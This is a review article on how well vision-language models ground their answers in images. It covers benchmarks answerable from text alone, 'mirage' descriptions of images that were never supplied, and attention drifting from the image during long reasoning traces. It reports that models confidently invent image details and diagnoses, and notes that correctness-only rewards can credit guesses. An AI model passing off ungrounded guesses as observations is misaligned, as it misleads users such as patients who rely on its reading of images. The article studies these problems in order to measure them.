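# Reasoning ability and visual grounding in multimodal models under distribution shift

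## What grounding and distribution shift mean, and how grounding is tested

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. Developers usually rate them by accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Accuracy doesn't show how the model arrived at an answer. The question "What colour is the banana?" has a likely answer even without the picture, so a model that replies "yellow" may not have used the image. Researchers therefore distinguish between reasoning well about a question and basing the answer on what the image shows. A growing body of work examines whether models can do one without the other, particularly on inputs unlike their training data.

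### How a vision-language model produces an answer

Most current models share a design that the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) divides into a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of small squares, for instance 14 by 14 pixels each, and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that represents the square's content. The connector converts these image tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence and generates its answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each to the sequence before computing the next.

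In this standard design, the encoder processes the image once, before the model starts its answer. The image tokens then stay the same while the text grows. The model combines the two through attention. For every new token, it computes a weight for each earlier token and mixes their information in those proportions. The weights in each calculation sum to one, so more weight on the text leaves less for the image, which has no guaranteed minimum share.

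The language model has also learned from enormous amounts of text, which gives it a strong language prior, a tendency to predict the answer from the words alone. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers "How many...?" questions with "two" because that was the most frequent answer in its training data.

A reasoning model is trained to write a chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. A common training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts each question several times, a program checks each final answer against the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, write the standard reward as r = 1 if â = a\*, and 0 otherwise, where â is the model's answer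 and a\* the correct one. The formula includes neither the trace nor the image, so a correct guess from the question's wording receives the same reward as a correct answer based on careful reading of the image.

### Grounding

A claim is grounded when it depends on the image and agrees with what the image shows. A correct guess made without using the image is not grounded, and neither is a misreading of the image. In this field, a hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support.

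A model's answer can depend on the wrong part of an image. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) therefore requires that the image affect the answer and that it do so through relevant content. A model that names a sport from the colour of the grass meets the first requirement but not the second. The paper's test runs the same question three times, with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant objects, and with only the irrelevant ones. A grounded answer should stay the same in the second run and change in the third.

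This check ignores whether the answer is correct, because correctness and grounding can vary independently. Suppose a model answers "yellow" when asked the color of a ripe banana in a photograph, but would give the same answer for a green one. Its answer is correct but ungrounded. Now suppose someone photographs a death cap, a poisonous mushroom, and asks whether it is safe to eat. The model correctly reports white gills and a ring on the stem, and would report something else if the mushroom looked different, but it concludes that the mushroom is edible. This answer is grounded but wrong, because the model identified the visible features correctly and made a mistake about which mushrooms are safe to eat.

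In computer vision, visual grounding also has an older, narrower meaning, which is locating the part of an image that matches a description, such as by drawing a box around "the book with three teddy bears on the cover". A model that can do this is not necessarily grounded in the broader sense. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report that training models to locate objects seemed at first to reduce hallucination, but that later work found no causal link between this training and fewer hallucinated objects.

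### Distribution shift and dissociation

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, who also offer a formal theory of the resulting loss in performance, separate three forms:

- In a visual shift, the pictures change while the questions stay familiar. A model that learned from clear daytime photographs gets the usual question, "How many cars are ahead?", about a road in heavy snow.
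- In a text shift, the pictures stay familiar while the wording changes. A tourist photographs an ordinary street and asks about it in Greek. Oh and colleagues created their text shifts in much this way, by translating English questions into Greek, Hindi, Korean and other languages.
- In a joint shift, both change. A farmer photographs a diseased leaf from a local crop and describes the problem in dialect.

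A joint shift can also change the relationship between picture and question. For example, the question "Is there a fracture?" might nearly always accompany an X-ray showing a fracture in the training data, while most X-rays in a screening clinic show none. A model that relies on its language prior will do well on the training data and badly in the clinic, and its accuracy on the training data won't reveal the problem. This is why research on grounding and distribution shift overlaps so much.

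A dissociation occurs when one ability holds up or improves while another fails. A general fall in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs does not count, because reasoning and grounding may have declined together. Either ability can be the one that fails. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on *EngIntervene*, a benchmark of 3,229 questions about engineering designs. They found that extra training on the benchmark's material improved recognition of components but not reasoning about how the components interact or what a design change would do. The opposite case, in which reasoning scores rise as grounding weakens, is harder to notice because the main reported score goes up.

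### Removing, blanking, shuffling and editing the image

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a single answer does not show whether the model used the image it was given, so researchers have to infer ungrounded answering by comparing responses with and without the image. The four main tests all make similar comparisons, keeping the question fixed and changing the image.

One way to test grounding is to remove the image and give the model only the question. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. Its mirage score is a model's accuracy without the image divided by its accuracy with it, so a score of 0.75 means that the model keeps three quarters of its accuracy without the image. The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt said the image was missing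 and told the model to guess than when the image was removed without comment. Tests that tell the model to guess may therefore understate how much of a benchmark a model can answer without images. The study covered GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all of which are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

**Blanking the image** means giving the model a plain grey picture, which is still an image but holds no information. A grey rectangle is also an extreme visual shift. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), which replaced image features with zeros, cautions that the resulting change may not reflect only the loss of visual information. Models can also learn to treat blanks as a special case, which makes passing a blank-image test weaker evidence of grounding. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method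 that eliminated invented answers to blank images across ten base models, but some invented answers remained when the model received a wrong image from the same field.

One test of grounding shuffles the images, so that each question receives a picture that belongs to another question. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) favoured this approach in *Perceptual Score* partly because it has no settings to choose, such as a shade of grey or a strength of noise. Every input also remains a realistic picture. However, a swapped picture may happen to fit its new question. *DRScaffold* (2026) left street scenes out of its shuffled-image test because streets can look so alike that a question may remain answerable. A wrong picture can also mislead a model, so the test does not separate the effect of losing the right picture from the effect of seeing a wrong one.

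**Editing the image** means changing only the part the question is about. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked yes/no questions about whether an object was present, after blacking out its exact outline, blacking out the whole rectangle around it, or replacing it with an unrelated object. Their results for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B show why editing can expose what removing the whole image misses. On POPE, a benchmark of such questions, removing the image cut the model's accuracy from 96% to 50%, which is chance, so by that test the model depends on the image. Yet on questions where the object was present in the original picture, the model said "yes" 96% of the time with that picture, 90% with the object blacked out and 74% with the rectangle blacked out. When a different object replaced it, making "yes" false, the model still said "yes" 35% of the time. Much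 of its evidence came from the surroundings, such as a baseball field that suggests a baseball glove.

Masking results need caution because an exact mask leaves a silhouette that can give the object away, and any black patch may disturb a model regardless of what it covers. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026), a study of the older model InstructBLIP, controls for the second problem with a mask of the same size in a random place. Edits are most informative when the correct new answer is known in advance. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, flipped overhead pictures of a road so that the lanes changed sides. A driving model that uses the picture should then swap "left" and "right".

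### Three scores and what they miss

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of medical models, turn these comparisons into three scores:

- Visual reliance score = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with a shuffled image
- Blank drop = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with a blank image
- Image sensitivity = the share of questions on which the answer with the real image differs from the answer with the shuffled one

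The visual reliance score is the share of questions that a model gets right only with the real image, minus the share that it gets right only with the wrong one. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) reports the two parts separately, as visual benefit and visual harm. This is good practice because a model that the real image helps on 20 questions and harms on 20 others scores zero, as does a model that ignores images. Parcalabescu and Frank raise a related objection to all scores based on accuracy. A model may rely heavily on the image but misread it, so that it answers wrongly with both images and again scores zero. A low visual reliance score therefore does not prove that a model ignores the image. High scores also need careful interpretation, since a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. Gat and colleagues suggest dividing the score by the model's accuracy to isolate its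 use of the image.

Blank drop has the same weaknesses as blank images, and refusals add another. If a model declines to answer about a grey rectangle, the refusal counts as an error and raises the score, regardless of how the model handles real images. De Curtò and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with a model that gave unreadable outputs on 54 of 144 blank frames and 1 of 144 real ones. Those outputs accounted for all of the model's apparently strong response to blank images, and its readable decisions showed no difference.

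Image sensitivity does not depend on correct answers, but it counts every change in a model's output, including random ones. Running the same image twice shows how much of the change is random. When de Curtò and colleagues did this, one model repeated its own action only 21% of the time. Its apparent dependence on the image, measured against blank frames, fell from 0.77 to about −0.02 once they subtracted this noise. The right target for image sensitivity is also below 100%. If half the correct answers to a set of yes/no questions are "yes", a perfectly grounded model should change its answer on only about half of random image swaps.

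Test results also depend on whether complete outputs or only extracted answers are compared. In the tests by Zafar, Murali and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's complete outputs, including the reasoning trace, were identical for real and shuffled images in 0.3% of cases, while its extracted answers were identical in 52%. Comparing complete outputs would have made the model look almost perfectly sensitive to the image. Comparing figures across studies also requires checking definitions. In this study, "shuffled" means that a picture was cut into patches and rearranged, and "image sensitivity" counts the answers that stay the same.

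### An example with 100 questions

Take two invented models and 100 multiple-choice questions, and assume that each model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with real images | 60 | 63 |
| Correct with shuffled images | 40 | 55 |
| Answers that change after shuffling | 55 | 30 |
| Visual reliance score | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Image sensitivity | 0.55 | 0.30 |

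B has the higher accuracy, but when the pictures are replaced with ones from other questions, it still gets 55 questions right and changes fewer answers.

The figures also limit how often the real image can have made the difference. Let b be the number of questions a model gets right only with the real image, and h the number it gets right only with the shuffled one. For A, b − h = 20, and b + h cannot exceed the 55 changed answers, so b lies between 20 and 37. For B, b − h = 8 and b + h is at most 30, so b lies between 8 and 19. The two ranges do not overlap. However the individual answers fell, B scores higher and depends less on the image. (A three-point lead on 100 questions could easily be chance, a caution that carries over to real studies: *Beyond Accuracy* used 100 questions per benchmark.)

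Researchers interpret such results in three ways. One view is that the benchmarks are at fault, because so many of their questions can be answered from the text alone that high scores never measured how well a model uses images. Another is that reasoning itself contributes, because as a trace gets longer, the model relies more on its own text and less on the image. A third is that the gap comes from choices about training data and rewards, and is closing as developers change them.

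## The view that benchmark scores do not measure seeing

Critics of current benchmarks think guessable questions explain most of the gap between reasoning scores and grounding. If they are right, this gap can arise without any fault inside the model. The argument is about ten years old.

### Language priors in older benchmarks

Researchers first encountered this problem in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering short questions about photographs. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), many questions in the early datasets had such predictable answers that models could guess them from the wording, which inflated the reported accuracy. In response, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, collected pairs of similar images that give different answers to the same question, so a model could not get both right from the words alone.

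Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, left the questions alone and changed how the data was divided. They grouped questions that share both their opening words and their correct answer, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. In the resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), "tennis" is the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions during training, and "skiing" is the most frequent in the test. Formally:

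P_train(answer | question type) ≠ P_test(answer | question type)

An ordinary random split gives the training and test sets similar distributions of answers for each question type. VQA-CP makes those distributions differ for 65 question types, according to *MUTANT* (2020), a later paper on the same problem. Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tested did significantly worse on VQA-CP than on the original data. This early experiment on distribution shift was unusually clean because the photographs and the wording stayed familiar and only the relationship between question and answer changed.

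Later benchmark developers tried to filter out the guessable questions. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MMMU-Pro* from MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. They removed the questions that text-only models could answer, added more answer options, and created a version in which the question appears inside the image. Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 percentage points lower than on MMMU. But this kind of filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering can answer without the image. By early 2026, GPT-5.1 could answer 829 of 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (48%) without the image, in a version with four options where random guessing gives 25%.

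### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

*Mirage*, which Asadi and colleagues published in March 2026, makes the fullest recent case for this view. The team wrote 200 questions that each ask about an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image attached. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including pathology, handwriting, astronomy and circuit diagrams. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

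Every frontier model in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60%. Most reached 90% to 100% when the prompt included an instruction, often used in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence. The invented details could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When the team asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question brought them back.

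Phantom-0 is a harsh test, because every question implies that an image exists. But so does a real question whose image failed to upload, and other researchers have seen similar behaviour on ordinary benchmark questions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports results from 28 models on 1,116 science questions with the images removed. Only 9.2% of the 31,248 answers included a statement that a necessary image was missing. The rest include refusals and empty outputs, so not all of them were mirages.

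Most of the invented medical diagnoses were diseases. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a diagnosis, without attaching one, 200 times for each of five image types: chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and skin mole. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma came up often. The prompt probably contributed, since it stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests that the training data may also contribute, because people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, and a model with no image may answer as if it had the most likely image for the question.

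### Passing benchmarks without images

Mirages would matter less to this debate if they usually led to wrong answers, so Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME test general visual understanding, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medical exams. The models' average mirage scores were 70% to 80%, meaning they kept most of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

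For the study's most extreme result, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA dataset, with every image removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

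The comparison was unfair to the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The result still counts against ReXVQA, because the wording of its questions and options must contain enough patterns for a model to pick the right answer more reliably than radiologists did with the X-rays. It is not evidence either way about whether a frontier model uses the X-ray when given one.

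Some of these regularities are wording cues of the kind found in badly written exams. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six medical benchmarks and found 306 repairable questions whose correct option was uniquely long or specific. When they evened out the options' length and specificity without changing the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 6.58 points. It fell by 4.77 points when they removed telltale phrases about location or direction, and by 3.50 when they rewrote wrong options containing giveaway words like "always" and "never". Across 13 configurations of open models, accuracy averaged 62.63% with all inputs, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options.

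Models can also answer some questions from general benchmarks without the images. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of questions from widely used benchmarks. The worst case was AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, where the models were right 66.7% of the time.

Asadi and colleagues think that models also use patterns too subtle for a person to spot. They base this on the test in which GPT-5.1 became less accurate when the prompt admitted that the image was missing and told it to guess. It scored higher without that wording in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2. Because the questions were the same, the team infers that a model behaving as if it has an image uses associations that it does not use when deliberately guessing. A more ordinary explanation is that being told to guess makes a model reason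 less carefully. The study did not look inside the model, and the team says its account of the mechanism is an inference. In a separate test, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned something about the benchmark itself.

### Correcting for chance

The mirage score makes these results look stronger than they are because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly with the images and 60% without them. Its mirage score is 60/80 = 0.75, which suggests that three quarters of its performance comes from the text. But random guessing would score 50%. The model is 30 points above chance with the images and 10 points above chance without them, so only a third of its advantage over chance remains when the images are removed.

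Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use a corrected score that subtracts the chance level c from both accuracies:

corrected score = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

The correction can separate benchmarks that look alike without it. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, the uncorrected ratio was 0.83 on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which has maths problems with diagrams. After correction, the ratio was 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse. The text accounts for most of the model's advantage over guessing only on MathVerse.

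Asadi and colleagues did not publish corrected scores, but their counts are enough to calculate them for three models on three benchmarks. The table assumes five options per question on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four on MMMU-Pro, as the study describes.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
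| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
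| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The corrected scores average 0.47, compared with 0.63 for the mirage scores. Text still accounts for a large part of performance on these benchmarks, but on average a little under half.

Two rows also conflict with one of the study's main claims. Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy that images added, which means that every mirage score should be above 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM are below 0.5. The counts come from the team's filtering experiment, which may have used different runs from the main comparison, but the claim is too strong as it stands.

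Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images on all three benchmarks and less accurate without them. This suggests that progress does not make models more dependent on text, even though the study reports that newer versions of a model can have higher mirage rates than older ones. A model can describe missing images more readily and still get more of its score from the images it receives.

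### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues doubt that new benchmarks will solve the problem, because public questions end up in the training data of the next generation of models. They propose to clean existing benchmarks instead, with a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Run every candidate model on the whole benchmark without images, and record which questions each one answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
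3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
4. Test the candidate models, with images, on the questions that remain.

The team applied it to three benchmarks and skipped the optional step. The third row of the table is a separate calculation of how many questions three models would remove by guessing at random.

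| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before and after | 1,730 → 428 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,042 → 240 |
| Share removed | 75% | 74% | 77% |
| Share that random guessing would remove | 58% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

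When three quarters of a benchmark is removed, much of the loss is luck, so the removal does not prove that three quarters of the questions were worthless. On questions with five options, three independent random guessers are all wrong with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. At least one of them would be right on the other 49% of questions, which would then be removed without any clue from the text. Asadi and colleagues do say that a high removal rate does not necessarily mean a benchmark is bad, but the reasons they list are leaked data and statistical patterns rather than chance.

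Adding models makes this worse. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* applied the B-Clean rule with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 4,751 questions from ten sources. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but it would have flagged 70% if all five models had guessed at random. For yes/no questions, the figures were 86% and 97%. The models fell below the guessing rate partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. The paper concludes that these counts are uninformative and that open-ended questions are a better guide because they have no fixed guessing rate. The rule flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions.

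The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning, which the team reads as a sign that text had inflated the original scores. This is weak evidence because only second and third place swapped in both cases, and the two models were within about two points of each other after cleaning. With 428 or 514 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points.

The fall on MicroVQA is much larger and harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 ended at 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text, so it selects questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Suppose a question describes a common experiment but the image shows an unusual outcome. All three models give the usual answer from the text, so the filter keeps the question. If GPT-5.1 still gives that answer when it has the image, it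 is wrong again. Enough of these errors would push its score below chance, so the low score does not show that it can barely read a microscope image. Some of the remaining questions may also be very hard or have errors in the answer key.

MedQA-MM shows the same effect. Wang and colleagues selected and repaired its 1,000 questions to resist shortcuts, and accuracy without images fell to 5.21%, far below chance. One way to reduce the problem is to filter questions with different models from the ones being tested. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of questions about traffic videos, uses LLaVA-OneVision only for evaluation, so its filters cannot select for that model's own mistakes.

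Discussions of the study paid too little attention to MMMU-Pro. After cleaning, this benchmark contains only questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without the image. With the image, the models answered 67% to 73% of them correctly. Variation between runs could explain some of these correct answers but nowhere near all of them, so the models were plainly using the images on this benchmark.

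### Answering without the image and ignoring it

A model that can answer a question from the text alone may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who can guess from a patient's history and symptoms what a scan will show can still read the scan. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say that they "do not claim that models never use images". Gary Marcus went further in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, taking the study as a reason to think that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* was more careful, noting that the researchers do not dispute that models can process images.

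*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, has a notation that makes the difficulty precise. It sorts questions into four groups according to whether a model is right with and without the image:

- p11 is the share that the model gets right both times.
- p10 is the share that it gets right only with the image.
- p01 is the share that it gets right only without the image.
- p00 is the share that it gets wrong both times.

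In these terms, the mirage score is (p11 + p01) / (p11 + p10). A large p11 pushes the score towards 1, but the test does not show whether the model read the image on all of the questions in that group or on none of them.

*JMed48k* tested 20 models and found that images corrected many of the proprietary models' answers (a large p10) and spoiled few (a small p01). Large open models such as Qwen3.5 VL 397B showed the same pattern more weakly, with p10 near 20% and p01 between 7% and 10%. For Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, the two rates were nearly equal, at 8.3% and 8.0%, so removing the images changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points.

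If a model gives the same answer when the image is degraded, that does not prove it ignored the image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three small open models on twelve benchmarks with blurred, masked and greyscale images. It warns that an unchanged answer can still be justified, because a degraded image may contain enough evidence for it.

What can fairly be said is that a benchmark with little information in its images cannot distinguish a model that looks from one that doesn't. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gives this idea a mathematical form. Let H(A | Q) be the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question, and H(A | Q, V) the uncertainty that remains after they also see the image. The difference is what the image contributes:

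β = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The paper proves that, on the standard training objective, the best possible model that ignores images does worse than the best possible model that uses them by exactly β, which is a property of the questions. When β is close to zero, the two models' results are almost identical, so a developer cannot tell from the results which kind of model they have built.

### Tests that require the image

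If weak questions are the problem, better questions should help, and several benchmarks show that they do. The same paper compared its five models with and without images on each of its ten sources. The images raised average accuracy only from 41% to 43% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 57% to 60% on MicroVQA. On DocVQA, they raised it from 12% to 89%. DocVQA asks about scanned documents, and details such as the total on an invoice are hard to guess without seeing the page. These were exploratory runs, and a limit on output length cut some answers short, but the limit is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

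Medical questions can also be hard to guess without the images. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) asks about CT and MRI scans, and several models scored at the 25% chance level on its multiple-choice questions when they were not given the scans. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), which tests how well models plan physical tasks from video, models without visual input scored 22% to 26% on six tasks with four options each. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell by 16.9 points without visual input.

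Better tests might also rank models differently, which would be further evidence that the old ones measured something other than seeing. *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can pick the one sequence of events that both fits the picture and makes causal sense. Each wrong option meets only one of these conditions. Scores correlated only weakly with existing benchmarks, and the best model on single-step image questions, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 68% against 88% for people. However, five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored exactly 0% on the hardest videos, where guessing among five options would give 20%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the choice of questions may have disadvantaged particular models, which would also weaken the correlation.

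More recent models score much higher with images when the questions allow it. In November 2026, *HumanVQA* reported that GPT-6 Luna scored 54.3% without images and 88.4% with them, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 55.2% to 93.5%.

The strongest test of this kind is *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which asks about things people infer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. Its 522 questions about images and videos are open-ended, so models can't infer the answer from a list of options. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, a mirage score of about 0.12. Only four questions were answered correctly without them on all three attempts. The study tested 25 models, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

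This result supports the complaint about older benchmarks, since it shows how little a model can score when the text does not reveal the answer. But people scored 93.1% on the same questions, nearly 40 points above the best model. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers from the 25 models by cause, and attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to wrong inferences about things the picture does not show, and 5% to faulty logic. The complaint about guessable questions cannot account for these errors, because the models had to use the picture to answer.

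## The view that longer reasoning draws models away from the image

Some researchers think that the longer reasoning traces that raise a model's scores on hard problems also weaken its grounding, causing it to misread what is plainly visible. There is good evidence that attention to the image falls as the trace grows. It is much less certain that this fall causes errors, and experiments that test this directly suggest a narrower problem.

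### How attention moves from the image to the text

The account starts from the fact that the number of image tokens is fixed, while each step of the trace adds text tokens that compete with them for attention. If a model spread its attention evenly, the image's share would be

share = N / (N + Q + y)

where N is the number of image tokens, Q the number of tokens in the question and y the number of tokens written so far. With 1,000 image tokens and 100 question tokens, the share starts at 91%, falls to 48% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and reaches 20% after 4,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and they give the image far less than this from the start, but the pressure is in the same direction.

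In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tracked attention in eight open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. In all eight, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising.

In this account, the language prior then fills in what the model no longer takes from the image. Suppose a trace begins by describing a kitchen counter, and several hundred tokens later the next step depends on what is on the counter. If the model attends mostly to its own text, "a kettle" is a likely continuation whether or not the photograph shows one. If it doesn't, later steps still build on the kettle as if it were an observation.

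There is good evidence that errors spread in this way. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, studied R1-Onevision-7B, a small open reasoning model. The hallucination rates in its traces and answers correlated above 0.96. When the model generated its answer, the image received less than 4% of the attention that went to the image and trace combined. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) similarly reports that traces without hallucinations almost always led to answers without them.

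### Reasoning models compared with their base models

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models. The reasoning models did worse on five hallucination benchmarks, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the extra training may have changed how the models use images regardless of how much they write.

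The team therefore also varied the length of the trace within the same model, using three methods:

- Budget forcing sets a fixed limit on the number of tokens in the trace.
- Test-time scaling stops the model partway and adds the word "Wait", which prompts it to continue.
- Latent state steering changes the numbers inside the model. The team averaged the model's internal states over long traces and over short ones, and took the difference, d = S_long − S_short. Adding a multiple of d to the state at each layer, S + αd, makes the trace longer when α is positive and shorter when it is negative. The team kept α between −0.15 and 0.15.

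Across five reasoning models and six benchmarks, accuracy generally rose as reasoning traces got longer, then fell. The best length depended on the task. Models did better with longer traces on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, and with short or moderate ones on MMHal-Bench, which tests for hallucination.

The rising part of the curve is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the account, in which every extra token weakens grounding. Accuracy dropped on both kinds of task when the models had to leave their traces empty, whereas that version predicts that perception would be most accurate with no reasoning at all. However, these models had learned to answer after writing a trace, so the unfamiliar format may itself have hurt accuracy.

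The falling part has problems too. The steering direction d comes from comparing long and short traces, and models tend to write long traces when a question is hard. Besides making a model write more, adding d may therefore make it behave as it does on hard questions. The traces were also short by current standards, at most about 600 tokens on reasoning tasks and 300 on perception tasks.

To summarise how perception changes with reasoning length, Liu and colleagues built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. On open-ended perception questions, GPT-4o gives each answer a score from 0 to 6, and anything below 3 counts as a hallucination. The accompanying score, RH-AUC, takes four steps to compute:

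1. Run the model at several reasoning lengths, and record its reasoning performance R and its perception performance H at each one.
2. Rescale R and H so that each runs from 0 to 1.
3. Sort the results from the lowest R to the highest.
4. Calculate the area under the curve of H against R:

RH-AUC = Σ (R_{i+1} − R_i) × (H_{i+1} + H_i) / 2

A high score is meant to show that perception does not decline as reasoning improves. The table gives the results and average trace length for nine models.

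| Model | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Length on perception / reasoning | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | 48.7% | 43.8% | 122 / 392 | 0.46 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | 50.6% | 42.5% | 134 / 473 | 0.47 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | 52.8% | 45.6% | 131 / 415 | 0.53 |
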